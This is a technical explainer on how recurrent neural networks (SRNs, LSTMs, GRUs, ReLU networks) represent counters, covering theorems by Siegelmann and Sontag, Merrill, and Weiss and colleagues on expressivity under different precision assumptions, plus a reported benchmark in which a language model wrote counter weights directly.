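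A recurrent network can count a single repeated symbol with few units by storing the count as non-binary digits. Each digit is a ring of units in which every unit copies its neighbour, with an update such as tanh(2 × neighbour). One unit in the ring starts positive and the others negative. The positive value moves one place per symbol, so a ring of five units counts modulo 5. Rings of 3, 5, 7 and 8 units, 23 in total, return to their joint starting pattern only after 3 × 5 × 7 × 8 = 840 symbols. No ring needs a carry from another, and the tanh again removes small errors. To report the length, the output for each number can add up the four units, one from each ring, that should be positive at that number. All four are positive only for the correct output.

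The proof by Weiss and colleagues does not rule out every way of counting. It covers only one recurrent layer and does not exclude codes that can represent the same count with several patterns. A network could also use two counters that only go up, one for each symbol, and compare them at the end. But both counters would grow with the length of the string, even if the difference between them stayed small.

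### Counters that a language model wrote

*Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani, 2026) tested whether OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra could write a network's weights directly. In one task, Astra received the weights of a recurrent ReLU network, which has no upper bound on its state, and had to write a GRU with the same outputs. Each source network had 40 to 52 units, which included a small state machine and two linked counters, but the order and scale of the units had been scrambled. The GRU could have 41 to 52 units, and each of its four outputs had to stay within 0.0001 of the original at every step, for up to 1,048,576 steps. Astra could not train anything and could run a network for only 4,096 steps at a time, so it had to calculate in advance that the counts would stay accurate over the longer runs.

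It succeeded on all 40 instances, with a largest output error of about 0.0000001. Its programs used five designs for the counters.

| Design | Instances | How it keeps the count |
|---|---|---|
| Digital counter | 17 | Gates driven so hard that 64-bit arithmetic makes them exactly 0 or 1 |
| One unit at a tiny scale | 11 | The count stays where tanh is almost a straight line |
| Self-resetting unit | 8 | The unit resets itself in every cycle |
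| Several scales | 3 | The errors of several units cancel |
| Geometric code | 1 | The state is multiplied instead of increased in equal steps |

At a tiny scale, the unit again acts as an equal-step counter. To hold the number 139 for all 1,048,576 time steps and lose less than half a count, it would need an increment below about 0.0000007 per count, assuming exact arithmetic.

The design with several scales gets by with much larger steps. Suppose that one unit stores a count u as tanh(su) and another stores it as tanh(2su). The first falls short of su by about (su)³/3. The second falls short of 2su by eight times as much, because doubling a number multiplies its cube by eight. So eight times the first value minus the second cancels this error, and what remains is about 6su. Dividing by 6s recovers the count:

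F(u) = (8 tanh(su) - tanh(2su)) / 6s

With s = 0.01 and u = 20, the first unit alone gives 19.74, while the combination gives 19.984. Each additional scale cancels the next largest error term. This is Richardson extrapolation, a method from numerical analysis.

Astra used six scales, from 2^-8 down to 2^-13, for counts up to 139. At a count of 139, a single unit at the finest scale would lose half a count in about 38 steps. With all six scales, the error per step is below 2.7 × 10^-13. Errors from earlier steps don't grow, because F never increases the distance between two values on this range. The total error over 2^20 steps is therefore less than 3 × 10^-7 of a count before rounding. Astra had estimated only the largest remaining error term, and Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani supplied the full proof.

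F is a weighted sum of tanh values, so an SRN could store a count in the same way without any gates, but it would need high precision. Astra's bound on the rounding error in 64-bit arithmetic is about 10^-11 of a count per step, or 0.00001 over the whole run. Rounding in 32-bit arithmetic is about 500 million times coarser, so the same bound would be thousands of counts. Even in 64-bit arithmetic, the bound would no longer guarantee a correct count after about 50 billion steps, whereas a gate that is exactly 0 or 1 leaves no error to build up.

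None of these GRUs counts without limit. The source networks' counters are modular, with moduli of up to a few hundred, and Astra chose the weights for a known maximum sequence length. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani note that the result is compatible with the limit Weiss and colleagues describe for GRUs. A small count stayed accurate over the million steps, but no counter held a number near a million.

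Small modular counters can still count very long periods when they are combined. In another task from the same benchmark, Astra had to find how often the outputs of a 23-unit ReLU network repeat. In one of these networks, two clocks with periods of 152 and 428 steps coincide every 16,264 steps, and each coincidence advances a chain of four counters that divide by 488, 234, 66 and 220. The last output repeats only after 26,966,815,349,760 steps. Astra calculated this from the weights without running the network.

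## How do LSTMs and ReLU networks count, and why do GRUs not?

A simple recurrent network passes its whole memory through a tanh at every step, so any method of counting with it has to work around that squashing. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) has a second memory, the cell state, which passes from one step to the next without being squashed. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced this design in 1997 to relieve the vanishing gradient problem, but it also lets the network count by adding to the cell state.

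### The LSTM as a counter

At each step an LSTM computes the following quantities, here in the form that Weiss and colleagues use.

| Quantity | Formula | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Forget gate | f_t = σ(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f) | 0 to 1 |
| Input gate | i_t = σ(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i) | 0 to 1 |
| Output gate | o_t = σ(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1} + b_o) | 0 to 1 |
| Candidate | g_t = tanh(W_c x_t + U_c h_{t-1} + b_c) | -1 to 1 |
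| Cell state | c_t = f_t c_{t-1} + i_t g_t | no limit |
| Hidden state | h_t = o_t tanh(c_t) | -1 to 1 |

Here σ is the sigmoid, a squashing function with outputs between 0 and 1. Each cell has its own gates and candidate, so the products in the last two formulas multiply one number by another.

The forget gate sets how much of the old cell state to keep, and the input gate sets how much of the candidate to add. When each gate is at 0 or 1, the cell has four possible operations.

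| Forget gate | Input gate | New cell state | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | old value + candidate | counts up if the candidate is 1, down if it is -1 |
| 1 | 0 | old value | holds the count |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | resets the count |
| 0 | 1 | candidate | replaces the count |

Weiss and colleagues build a counter machine from the first three. The last is essentially the SRN's update, so an LSTM can also do whatever an SRN can. The original LSTM had no forget gate. *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (2015) notes that this is equivalent to fixing f_t at 1. The original LSTM's cells could therefore add and hold but not reset.

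One LSTM cell is enough to count a^n b^n. In this example, all three gates have a bias of 20 and no other weights, so they stay at 1. The candidate has a weight of 10 for a and -10 for b. On aaabbb, the cell takes these values.

| Symbol | Candidate | Cell state | Hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | 0 | 0 |
| a | 1 | 1 | 0.762 |
| a | 1 | 2 | 0.964 |
| a | 1 | 3 | 0.995 |
| b | -1 | 2 | 0.964 |
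| b | -1 | 1 | 0.762 |
| b | -1 | 0 | 0 |

The string abab also ends with a count of 0, so the network needs a few more cells to remember whether it has seen an a after a b. Those cells only have to track a finite set of states. The gates and the candidate also receive the previous hidden state, so the same symbol can raise the count in one situation and lower it in another. The language a^n b a^n requires this, because each a must raise the count before the b and lower it after. Weiss and colleagues report that an LSTM can learn to do this.

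### Why saturated gates are easy to hold

A sigmoid never reaches 1 in exact arithmetic, but 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to exactly 1 once its input exceeds about 17, and does the same to tanh once its input exceeds about 9. The weights above therefore give steps of exactly 1 and -1, and so do all larger weights. A small change to a weight or some noise in the hidden state doesn't change the count. Weiss and colleagues therefore argue that this setting is relatively easy to reach and maintain.

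If the forget gate's value f is below 1, the count leaks. Each step removes a fraction 1 - f of the cell's value, so a cell that adds 1 per symbol can never rise above 1/(1 - f). The leak also causes errors in much smaller counts. After n a's and n b's, the cell ends at roughly -n²(1 - f) instead of 0, because it leaked throughout the time its count was positive. The table assumes that everything except the forget gate is exact.

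| Input to the forget gate | Forget gate | Ceiling on the count | Largest n with an error below half a count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.9933 | 149 | 8 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 22,027 | 105 |
| 15 | 0.9999997 | 3.3 million | 1,278 |

An LSTM with a gate value of 0.99995 miscounts strings of a little over 200 symbols, even though that value looks like 1 on a plot. El-Naggar and colleagues briefly checked their trained LSTMs for saturation and found it in only a few.

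Even a perfect LSTM counter stops at 2^24 in 32-bit arithmetic, as the SRN unit with tiny steps did. The counter is "unbounded" in the sense that its update sets no limit, but the number format still does. Each extra bit of precision doubles the LSTM counter's range, whereas it let the one-unit SRN that adds 0.1 per symbol count only about one and a half more symbols.

### Reading the count

The rest of the network receives the cell state only through h_t = o_t tanh(c_t). Comparing the count with zero is easy, since the hidden state is 0 for a count of 0 and at least 0.76 for any higher count. (Too many b's make it negative, so the classifier has to check both sides of zero.)

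Large counts are much harder to tell apart. The hidden state is 0.995 at a count of 3 and 0.9999 at 5, and with 32-bit rounding it is exactly 1 for every count of 10 or more. If a network counts a's in one cell and b's in another, then after 50 a's and 51 b's both cells hold the right number, but both hidden values are 1. Weiss and colleagues therefore say that an LSTM with this tanh cannot reliably compare two counters. It can still recognise a^n b^n by keeping the difference in a single cell and comparing that with zero.

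There is no such workaround when the network must report the length, because the output layer needs the count itself. Smaller steps help somewhat. With a candidate of 0.01 instead of 1, the hidden state keeps changing visibly for a few hundred symbols. This brings back a milder form of the SRN's trade-off between range and resolution. It is milder because the LSTM squashes only a copy of the count, so the distortion does not build up from step to step.

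Dave and colleagues point out that a saturated hidden state also has an advantage. The gates take the hidden state as input, so they stay steadier when it barely changes, and steady gates keep the count accurate. However, saturation also makes the classifier's task harder.

The direct remedy is to drop the output tanh and let h_t = o_t c_t, which Weiss and colleagues allow as a variant. But Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015), in *LSTM*, compared the standard LSTM with eight variants in 5,400 training runs on speech, handwriting and music, and found that removing the output tanh made results significantly worse on all three tasks. They suggest that the tanh prevents an unbounded cell state from spreading through the network and destabilising learning.

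Peephole connections give the gates a direct view of the cell state and leave the output as it was. With a peephole weight p, the output gate becomes

o_t = σ(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1} + p c_t + b_o)

and the other two gates get a similar term with c_{t-1}. If p is 20 and the bias is -990, with the other weights at zero, the gate's input is -10 at a count of 49 and +10 at a count of 50. The gate is almost closed at 49 and almost fully open at 50, although tanh(c_t) is the same for both. Gers, Schraudolph and Schmidhuber (2002), in *Learning Precise Timing with LSTM Recurrent Networks*, trained LSTMs with peepholes to distinguish spikes 50 steps apart from spikes 49 steps apart, without any shorter examples to learn from.

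In the version that Greff and colleagues describe, each gate receives only its own cell's value, so a peephole compares a count with a fixed number. *Counting in Language with RNNs* (Fun, Bokhnyak and Zuppichini, 2018) writes out an earlier version, in which each gate receives a weighted sum of all the cells. With weights of 1 and -1, a gate can compare two counts of any size.

### The ReLU network

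A different way to remove the ceiling is to keep the SRN's design and change its squashing function. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise, so the update is

h_t = max(0, W x_t + U h_{t-1} + b)

Chen, Gilroy and colleagues (2017) count input symbols with a single ReLU unit in *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers*. The unit computes h_t = max(0, h_{t-1} + 1), so its state goes 1, 2, 3 and so on.

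A single unit can also count down, but it stops at zero. If each a adds 1 and each b subtracts 1, the string aabbb takes the unit through 1, 2, 1, 0, 0, and the extra b doesn't change the count. On baab, the first b has no effect, so the unit ends at 1 even though the string has as many b's as a's. Valid Dyck-1 strings never take the count below zero, so one unit can follow them. For the general case, Weiss and colleagues use two units that only count up. One adds 1 for every "up" symbol, the other adds 1 for every "down" symbol, and the network compares their difference with zero. On aaabbb they behave as follows.

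| Symbol | First unit (a's) | Second unit (b's) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| a | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| a | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| b | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| b | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| b | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The recurrent matrix U is the identity matrix here, so each unit copies its own old value and is unaffected by the other. Neither unit reaches the flat part of the ReLU, and the arithmetic is exact up to the limit of the number format. But on a long run of ()(), both units keep increasing, while an LSTM cell only alternates between 0 and 1.

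A ReLU network does not squash its counts into a fixed range, so it can read large counts as easily as small ones. For a whole number x, the difference between max(0, x) and max(0, x - 1) is 1 if x is at least 1 and 0 otherwise, which turns a count into a yes-or-no signal. Chen and colleagues use this difference in a three-unit network that assigns a probability of almost 1 to the string of exactly 100 a's. The network can also easily report a string's length, because one unit already holds it.

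The ReLU network lacks the LSTM's reset. Its input can change the next state only by adding a constant, positive or negative, so an input that subtracts 1,000 empties a counter only if it holds 1,000 or less. An LSTM multiplies the count by its forget gate, so it can empty a counter of any size in one step.

*Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (2026) still represents each counter as a pair of non-negative parts. A small ReLU network computes whether the two parts are equal, to within a third. This tolerance is safe because unequal true counts differ by at least one. Both parts grow at most linearly with input length, so the number of bits they need grows only logarithmically.

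### Why ReLU counters are hard to train

A squashing function limits how large a badly chosen weight can make the state, but a ReLU does not. If a ReLU unit's recurrent weight is 1.01 instead of 1, a contribution from 1,000 steps earlier is multiplied by about 21,000. At 0.99, it is divided by about 23,000. Gradients pass through the same multiplications, so they can also explode or vanish. Weiss and colleagues give exploding gradients as the reason these networks are notoriously hard to train.

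A network learns more easily when its weights start close to the right values. Le, Jaitly and Hinton (2015), in *A Simple Way to Initialize Recurrent Networks of Rectified Linear Units*, set the recurrent matrix to the identity and the biases to zero before training, so that each unit begins by copying its state and adding the input. They tested these networks on a task close to counting, which is to read a long list of random numbers and report the sum of the two marked ones. The ReLU networks learned it about as well as LSTMs on lists of up to 400 numbers. For ordinary tanh networks, no combination of training settings worked on lists of 200 or more.

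Training the ReLU networks remained delicate. For recognising handwritten digits read one pixel at a time, the best learning rate was 0.00000001 for the ReLU network and 0.01 for the LSTM. On speech, ReLU networks that started from the full identity matrix learned slowly and poorly, and training sometimes diverged. Le and colleagues suspect that the network kept adding up near-identical inputs from neighbouring moments. Multiplying the identity by 0.01 solved the problem, but a unit with that recurrent weight loses 99% of its count at every step. *Improving performance of recurrent neural network with relu nonlinearity* (2015) also suggests that starting from the identity may make these networks sensitive to their training settings, because every small disturbance of the input stays in the state.

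A ReLU counter has no saturated setting to settle into either, so its recurrent weight must be exactly 1 and its steps up and down must be the same size. If each *a* adds 1 and each *b* subtracts 0.999, the count is off by one after 1,000 pairs. *Formal and Empirical Studies of Counting Behaviour in ReLU RNNs* (El-Naggar, Ryzhikov and colleagues, 2023) gives three conditions on the weights of a single ReLU cell under which it counts exactly, even on very long strings. The networks trained in the study never met these conditions exactly.

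### The GRU averages where the LSTM adds

The gated recurrent unit (GRU) dates from 2014 and simplifies the LSTM. It has two gates and no separate cell state:

z_t = σ(W_z x_t + U_z h_{t-1} + b_z)

r_t = σ(W_r x_t + U_r h_{t-1} + b_r)

g_t = tanh(W_h x_t + U_h (r_t h_{t-1}) + b_h)

h_t = z_t h_{t-1} + (1 - z_t) g_t

The update gate z_t decides how much of the old state to keep, and the reset gate r_t decides how much of the old state enters the candidate g_t. (Some papers, including that of Fun and colleagues, swap z_t and 1 - z_t.)

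The two weights in the last line add up to 1, so the new state is a weighted average of the old state and the candidate, and lies between them. The candidate is a tanh output, which is always between -1 and 1. Since the state starts at 0, it also stays between -1 and 1, whatever weights the network learns.

A GRU can take equal steps inside the interval only if its gate keeps adjusting, because the state changes by (1 - z_t)(g_t - h_{t-1}), which depends on the previous state. The table gives the value of 1 - z_t needed for a step of 0.1, with a candidate g_t of 1 for counting up and -1 for counting down.

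| Current state | 1 - z_t to add 0.1 | 1 - z_t to subtract 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 0.4 | 0.167 | 0.071 |
| 0.8 | 0.500 | 0.056 |
| 0.9 | 1.000 | 0.053 |

These values lie on the sloping part of the sigmoid. At a value of 0.1, an error of 0.1 in the gate's input changes the step by about 9%, while the same error would not affect the step if the gate were saturated with an input of 20. Keeping the gate fixed and letting the candidate follow the state doesn't help, because then the candidate must take exact unsaturated values. Weiss and colleagues conclude that such solutions are much harder to find and to keep stable.

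If the gate doesn't adjust, steps up shrink as the count rises and steps down grow. With z_t fixed at 0.9, the string aaabbb gives

0.1, 0.19, 0.271, 0.144, 0.030, -0.073

so the state is already below zero when the string ends. After 100 a's the state is 0.99997, and the seventh b takes it below zero. After 200 a's it is again the seventh b. El-Naggar and colleagues saw the same pattern in trained GRUs, which took larger steps down when the count was high and failed soon after a long run of closing brackets began. Fun and colleagues plotted the states of two networks that had learned a^n b^n. The LSTM moved by about 0.4 for every a, and the GRU's steps became smaller and smaller.

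A GRU cannot use saturated gates to count indefinitely. A unit keeps its value when z_t is 1 and replaces it when z_t is 0, but no setting of z_t lets it add to that value. Keeping and replacing are the operations a finite automaton needs, and GPT-6 Astra's digital counters relied on them.

### Tying the LSTM's gates

An LSTM loses its counter if its input and forget gates have to add up to 1. Greff and colleagues tested this variant, in which f_t = 1 - i_t and the cell update becomes

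c_t = (1 - i_t) c_{t-1} + i_t g_t

This is the same average the GRU takes, so the cell state stays between -1 and 1. Of the four operations possible with saturated gates, only holding and replacing remain, because counting needs both gates at 1 and resetting needs both at 0.

Greff and colleagues found that tying the gates did not significantly change average performance on speech, handwriting or music, so good results on such tasks are little evidence of whether a network can count. They also suggest that a GRU works well without an output tanh because its state is bounded.

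Fun and colleagues separated a GRU's gates, which should let it add, but the modified network did about as well on a^n b^n as an ordinary two-unit GRU. They suspect that the remaining differences from the LSTM, such as the missing output gate, explain this. Another possible reason is that the growing count now feeds straight into the gates, with no tanh in between, and can push them away from the values that counting needs.

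| Network | Is the memory bounded? | Does it add? | How it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRN | yes, between -1 and 1 | only approximately, near zero | small steps or shrinking distances over a limited range; cycles for modular counts |
| GRU | yes, between -1 and 1 | no, it averages | shrinking or finely adjusted steps over a limited range; saturated gates for modular counts |
| LSTM | no | yes | one cell goes up and down, holds and resets; easy to compare with zero |
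| LSTM with tied gates | yes, between -1 and 1 | no, it averages | as in a GRU |
| ReLU network | only from below, at 0 | yes | two rising units, whose difference the network compares with zero |

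## What has been proved, and how can Turing completeness and finite-state limits both hold?

Two theorems about simple recurrent networks seem to contradict each other. In *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets*, Siegelmann and Sontag (1992) proved that networks very similar to SRNs can simulate any Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory. One network of 1,058 units can run any program. In 2019, Merrill proved that SRNs recognise exactly the regular languages, those that finite automata recognise. But a network that can run any program can recognise a^n b^n, which no finite automaton can.

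Both proofs are correct. They make different assumptions about how precisely the network stores its numbers and how long it may run.

### A stack in the digits of one number

A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one position at a time. Siegelmann and Sontag cut the tape at the machine's current position and treat the two halves as stacks. A stack is a list that changes only at its top, where the machine can add a symbol ("push") or remove one ("pop"). To move along the tape, the machine pops a symbol from one stack and pushes it onto the other.

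The network stores each stack as a single number g between 0 and 1. In the base-4 digits of g, 1 stands for a stored 0 and 3 for a stored 1, with the top symbol first. For an empty stack, g is 0. The squashing function, here called clip, turns negative numbers into 0 and numbers above 1 into 1, and leaves numbers in between unchanged.

| Operation | Formula |
|---|---|
| Push a 0 | g/4 + 1/4 |
| Push a 1 | g/4 + 3/4 |
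| Read the top symbol s | s = clip(4g - 2) |
| Pop the top symbol s | 4g - 2s - 1 |
| Check that the stack is not empty | clip(4g) = 1 |

Pushing 1, 0 and 1 onto an empty stack gives 0.75, then 0.4375, then 0.859375. Reading the top gives clip(1.4375) = 1, and popping it returns the stack to 0.4375.

Leaving the digits 0 and 2 unused creates a gap between the values of stacks with a 0 on top, which are always below 0.5, and those with a 1 on top, which are always at least 0.75. One multiplication and one clip therefore give exactly 0 or 1. In ordinary binary, the two values could be arbitrarily close (0.0111... and 0.1000), and no fixed weight could separate them.

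The network also has to choose between operations, and it cannot do so by multiplying one unit's value by another's. Siegelmann and Sontag use negative inputs instead. Suppose a control unit c is 1 when the network should pop the stack and 0 when it should leave the stack alone. The new value is

clip( clip(4g - 2s + 3c - 4) + clip(g - c) )

If c is 1, the first inner term is the popped stack and the second is 0. If c is 0, the first inner term is 0 and the second is g. The network computes the inner clips in one update and the outer clip in the next. Extra updates work like extra layers, so the limit that Weiss and colleagues proved for binary counters does not apply here. Their proof assumes one update per symbol.

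If the Turing machine takes T steps, the network takes about 4T updates, plus a number proportional to the input length. The network may therefore run long after the input ends. A separate output unit switches on when the answer is ready. An earlier proof in *Turing computability with neural nets* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1991) used up to 100,000 units and a less compact encoding that made the simulation exponentially slower.

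The construction also needs unlimited precision, because each stored symbol takes up two binary digits. In exact arithmetic, a network that pushes a 0 for every *a* has an unbounded counter. In 32-bit arithmetic, the stack holds only 12 symbols, and every push after that leaves the number unchanged.

The clip function also matters because it leaves numbers between 0 and 1 unchanged, whereas tanh would distort the stack at every update. Siegelmann and Sontag acknowledged that the standard sigmoid raises technical difficulties, but expected modifications to solve them.

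When these networks use exact arithmetic, no algorithm can decide in general whether one will settle at a fixed point from a given starting state. On a real computer, running the network until a state repeats would in principle answer the question.

Siegelmann and Sontag also note that if a hard threshold replaces the clip function, each unit has only two possible values, so the network can simulate nothing more powerful than a finite automaton. Merrill's theorem concerns essentially this kind of network.

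### Weights scaled to infinity

Merrill requires the network to work in real time, with one update per symbol, and allows each unit a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input length. He then multiplies every weight and bias by a number N and lets N grow without limit. In the limit, every tanh becomes a step function from -1 to 1, and every sigmoid becomes one from 0 to 1. Later papers call the result a saturated network.

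Scaling stops the simplest SRN counter from counting. With N = 10, the update tanh(h + 0.1) becomes tanh(10h + 1). The unit's state is 0.76 after one symbol and almost exactly 1 from the second symbol on. In the limit, the state shows only whether the network has read any input. The unit that counts in tiny steps fails in the same way. Codes that keep every unit near -1 or 1 still work after scaling, including the rings that count modulo 3 or 5.

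Each unit of a saturated SRN is at -1 or 1, so a network with k units has at most 2^k states, however long the input gets. The network is therefore a finite automaton, which proves the upper bound.

Merrill also shows the converse, that an SRN can simulate any finite automaton. Each unit applies a threshold to a weighted sum, which can't compute whether exactly one of two conditions holds. For PARITY, this means a single unit can't track whether the number of 1s so far is odd, because it would have to be on when either the old count was odd or the new symbol is 1, but not both. Merrill instead uses one unit for each pair of a state and a symbol, which is on if the automaton was in that state when it read that symbol. The unit for (q0, 1) turns on if the current symbol is 1 and the previously active unit was one that led to q0. A threshold on a weighted sum can check that both conditions hold.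 On the input 110, the active unit is (q0, 1), then (q1, 1), then (q0, 0). The last pair leads to q0, so the count is even and the network rejects the string. The network has five units in total, four for the pairs and one to mark the start of the input.

In a saturated LSTM, each step either keeps the cell's value or resets it to 0, and then adds -1, 0 or 1. Only two new values can appear per step, one above the previous maximum and one below the previous minimum. After n symbols, a cell therefore has at most 2n + 1 possible values.

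| Saturated network | Maximum number of states after n symbols | Languages it recognises |
|---|---|---|
| SRN with k units | 2^k | exactly the regular languages |
| GRU with k units | 3^k | exactly the regular languages |
| LSTM with k cells | (2n + 1)^k, or O(n^k) | all those of simple counter machines, and possibly more |

After 100 symbols, two SRN units have at most 4 states and two LSTM cells at most 40,401. Merrill also gives an upper limit for the LSTM: it recognises only languages that a machine can handle in real time with memory that grows as the logarithm of the input length. (The paper originally called these the real-time counter languages, and a later revision corrects this.)

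The theorem is about saturated networks, whose weights go to infinity, but real networks have finite weights. If a saturated network recognises a language, then for any maximum length there are finite weights that give the right answer on all strings up to that length. However, a network with finite weights may also have abilities that it loses as the weights go to infinity. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out an SRN that counts to a few thousand, and Merrill trained some that did.

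These networks had two hidden units and learned to predict the next symbol in strings of n a's, n b's and a final c. They were trained on strings with n from 5 to 1,000 and tested on strings with n from 2,000 to 2,200. Merrill then repeated the experiment, adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the state at every step.

| Network | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy with noise |
|---|---|---|
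| SRN | 100.0% | 49.9% |
| GRU | 99.9% | 53.9% |
| LSTM | 99.9% | 99.9% |

All three networks predicted the final c correctly every time, even with noise. The noisy SRN and GRU probably did this by predicting c throughout the b's as well, which would explain why they were right only about half the time overall. The LSTM may have counted only approximately if the noise was also present in the test. A cell with steps of 1 that receives this much noise drifts by about six counts over 4,000 symbols, and an accuracy of 99.9% allows about four errors per string.

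The experiment supports a narrower reading of the theorem, in which it describes which counters withstand disturbance. Ackerman and Cybenko (2020), in *A Survey of Neural Networks and Formal Languages*, likewise call the infinite-weight analysis pessimistic but reasonable for noisy data.

### What the output function adds

Which languages a network can recognise depends on both its memory and the output function that accepts or rejects the input based on the final state. Merrill, Weiss and colleagues (2020), in *A Formal Hierarchy of RNN Architectures*, call this function the decoder and analyse it separately. They also classify saturated networks by how many bits of memory they can use on an input of length n. SRNs and GRUs can use a constant number, LSTMs a number proportional to log n, and networks with a built-in stack a number proportional to n.

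Two networks with the same amount of memory can still differ in what they recognise. The quasi-recurrent network (QRNN), a faster relative of the LSTM, has the same additive cell, so it can count. But its gates and candidate depend only on the last few input symbols, not on the hidden state, so the count cannot affect later updates to the cell.

With a linear decoder, which compares one weighted sum with a threshold, a saturated LSTM can recognise a^n b^n but a one-layer QRNN cannot. During a long run of b's, the QRNN receives the same recent symbols at every step, so each counter either changes by a fixed amount or is reset to the same value. The weighted sum therefore changes in equal steps. Accepting only the right string would require the sum to be below the threshold after n - 1 b's, above it after n, and below it again after n + 1, but a sum that changes in equal steps cannot rise and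 then fall.

The LSTM avoids this by using two cells. One holds the number of a's minus the number of b's, the other holds the reverse, and neither goes below zero. Both are zero only if the numbers are equal, which one weighted sum can check. A third cell records whether an a has come after a b. The first two cells can stop at zero only because their gates receive the hidden state, which shows whether the count has reached zero.

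A decoder with two layers solves the QRNN's problem, since it can check separately that the difference is at most 0 and at least 0. But no decoder helps with a slightly different language, in which a^n b^n comes first and anything may follow. Merrill and colleagues compare two strings, where j is larger than the number of recent symbols the QRNN can see:

a^j b^j a^j b^j a^j b^j

a^j b^(j-1) a^j b^(j+1) a^j b^j

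The two strings differ only in the position of one b, which moves from the first block of b's to the second. Only the first string belongs to the language. The QRNN makes the same updates on both strings, in a different order. Order doesn't affect a sum, and any counter that resets does so again in the last part, which the two strings share. Both strings therefore leave the same final state, so no decoder can tell them apart. An LSTM can detect when its count returns to zero and store that fact in another cell. A second QRNN layer also solves the problem.

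Merrill and colleagues trained ordinary, unsaturated networks on strings of up to 64 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 2,048. They first used, by mistake, a QRNN whose input and forget gates add up to 1, which turns its counter into an average, and then reran the experiments with the correct version. On a language where the numbers of a's and b's must differ by less than 5, every network scored 100% at length 64, but the accuracy of the one-layer QRNN with a linear decoder fell sooner than that of the others as strings got longer. On a^n b^n followed by anything, the one-layer QRNN did worse than the LSTM with either decoder. These results fit the theory, but the perfect scores at length 64 are weak evidence for it, because a finite automaton could also do well on strings whose counts resemble those in training.

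### Fixed precision makes the LSTM finite too

In Merrill's theorems, the number of bits can grow with the length of the input. If the number format is fixed, an LSTM is a finite automaton, like any other recurrent network. With p significant binary digits, its counter stops increasing at 2^p.

| Number format | Significant binary digits | Where a counter that adds 1 stops |
|---|---|---|
| bfloat16, common in machine learning | 8 | 256 |
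| 16-bit half precision | 11 | 2,048 |
| 32-bit | 24 | 16,777,216 |
| 64-bit | 53 | about 9 × 10^15 |

In bfloat16, the next number after 256 is 258. The sum 256 + 1 lies halfway between them, and the usual rounding rule returns 256. A cell that adds 1 for each a therefore stops at 256, even if it reads 300 a's. It still counts down correctly, so 300 b's take it to -44, and the network rejects a valid string. The network also accepts 300 a's followed by 256 b's, which is invalid. Smaller steps do not help, because a cell that adds 1/1,024 per symbol stops at 1/4, also after 256 steps.

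*Lower Bounds on the Expressivity of Recurrent Neural Language Models* (Svete, Nowak and colleagues, 2024) groups Weiss and colleagues' analysis with Merrill's as one in which precision grows logarithmically, although Weiss and colleagues have "finite precision" in their title. It places Siegelmann and Sontag's analysis among those that need unbounded precision. Results about what recurrent networks can compute differ between finite, logarithmically growing and unbounded precision.

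| Bits per number | Time | What can the network recognise? |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | As many updates as it needs | Anything a Turing machine can (Siegelmann and Sontag) |
| Proportional to log n | One update per symbol | Regular languages for a saturated SRN or GRU, counting languages for an LSTM (Merrill) |
| Fixed | One update per symbol | At most the regular languages, for every recurrent network |

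Logarithmic growth in precision is a much milder assumption than unlimited precision. Counting a million symbols takes 20 bits, while storing them on Siegelmann and Sontag's stack takes two million. A 64-bit counter is large enough for any input a network will ever process, so the LSTM's theoretical ability to count describes well what it can represent in practice.

The separation between SRNs and LSTMs also depends on using the same weights for every length. For any maximum N, an SRN unit with a step of about 2/N² can count to N, and the number of bits it needs grows only with log N. But counting past N requires a smaller step, and so different weights, whereas an LSTM can keep the same weights and needs only a number format with more bits.

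Within a fixed 32-bit format, an SRN unit that counts in tiny steps can count as far as an LSTM cell, but it tolerates far less disturbance. For networks on real computers, the theorems are therefore best read as describing how robust a counter is and how efficiently it uses its bits.

### Number format, rounding and evaluation order

In *An Algebraic View of the Expressivity of Recurrent Language Models*, Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud (2026) argue that a claim about what a network can recognise must state not only the precision, such as 32 bits, but also which numbers the format contains, how it rounds, what happens on overflow, and the order in which the computer performs the operations.

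The order of operations matters because rounded addition isn't associative. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (1 + 2^24) - 2^24 is 0, but 1 + (2^24 - 2^24) is 1. Order can also change how high a counter can count. Adding 512 ones in bfloat16 one at a time gives 256. If the ones are added in pairs, then the pairs are added together, and so on, every partial sum is a power of two, so the result is 512. Software often regroups operations in this way for speed. Nowak and colleagues therefore require the order within each update to be fixed, and each update to finish before the next one begins.

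Overflow rules can also turn a linear update into a nonlinear one. Suppose the format holds whole numbers from -127 to 127 and replaces anything outside that range with the nearest limit. Subtracting 127 from -30 gives -157, which is replaced by -127, so adding 127 back gives 0. Starting from 30, the same two steps give -97 and then 30. The two steps therefore compute a ReLU, and Nowak and colleagues show that a formally linear network can use them to simulate any finite automaton.

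They also state that Siegelmann and Sontag's construction, run in floating-point arithmetic with a fixed order of operations, cannot even recognise all regular languages. This is probably because the network first copies its input onto a stack, and a 32-bit stack holds only about a dozen symbols.

The main case study is the diagonal state-space model, a recurrent design that updates each number in its state separately, using z → az + b. The values of a and b depend on the input but not on the other numbers in the state. Nonlinear functions appear only between layers. Whether a model with this update can count depends on the kind of arithmetic it uses.

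| Arithmetic | Multiplier a | Moduli the model can count |
|---|---|---|
| Floating point | never negative | none |
| Floating point | positive or negative | powers of 2, with extra layers for 4 and above |
| Unsigned p-bit integers that wrap around | never negative | powers of 2, up to 2^p in one layer |

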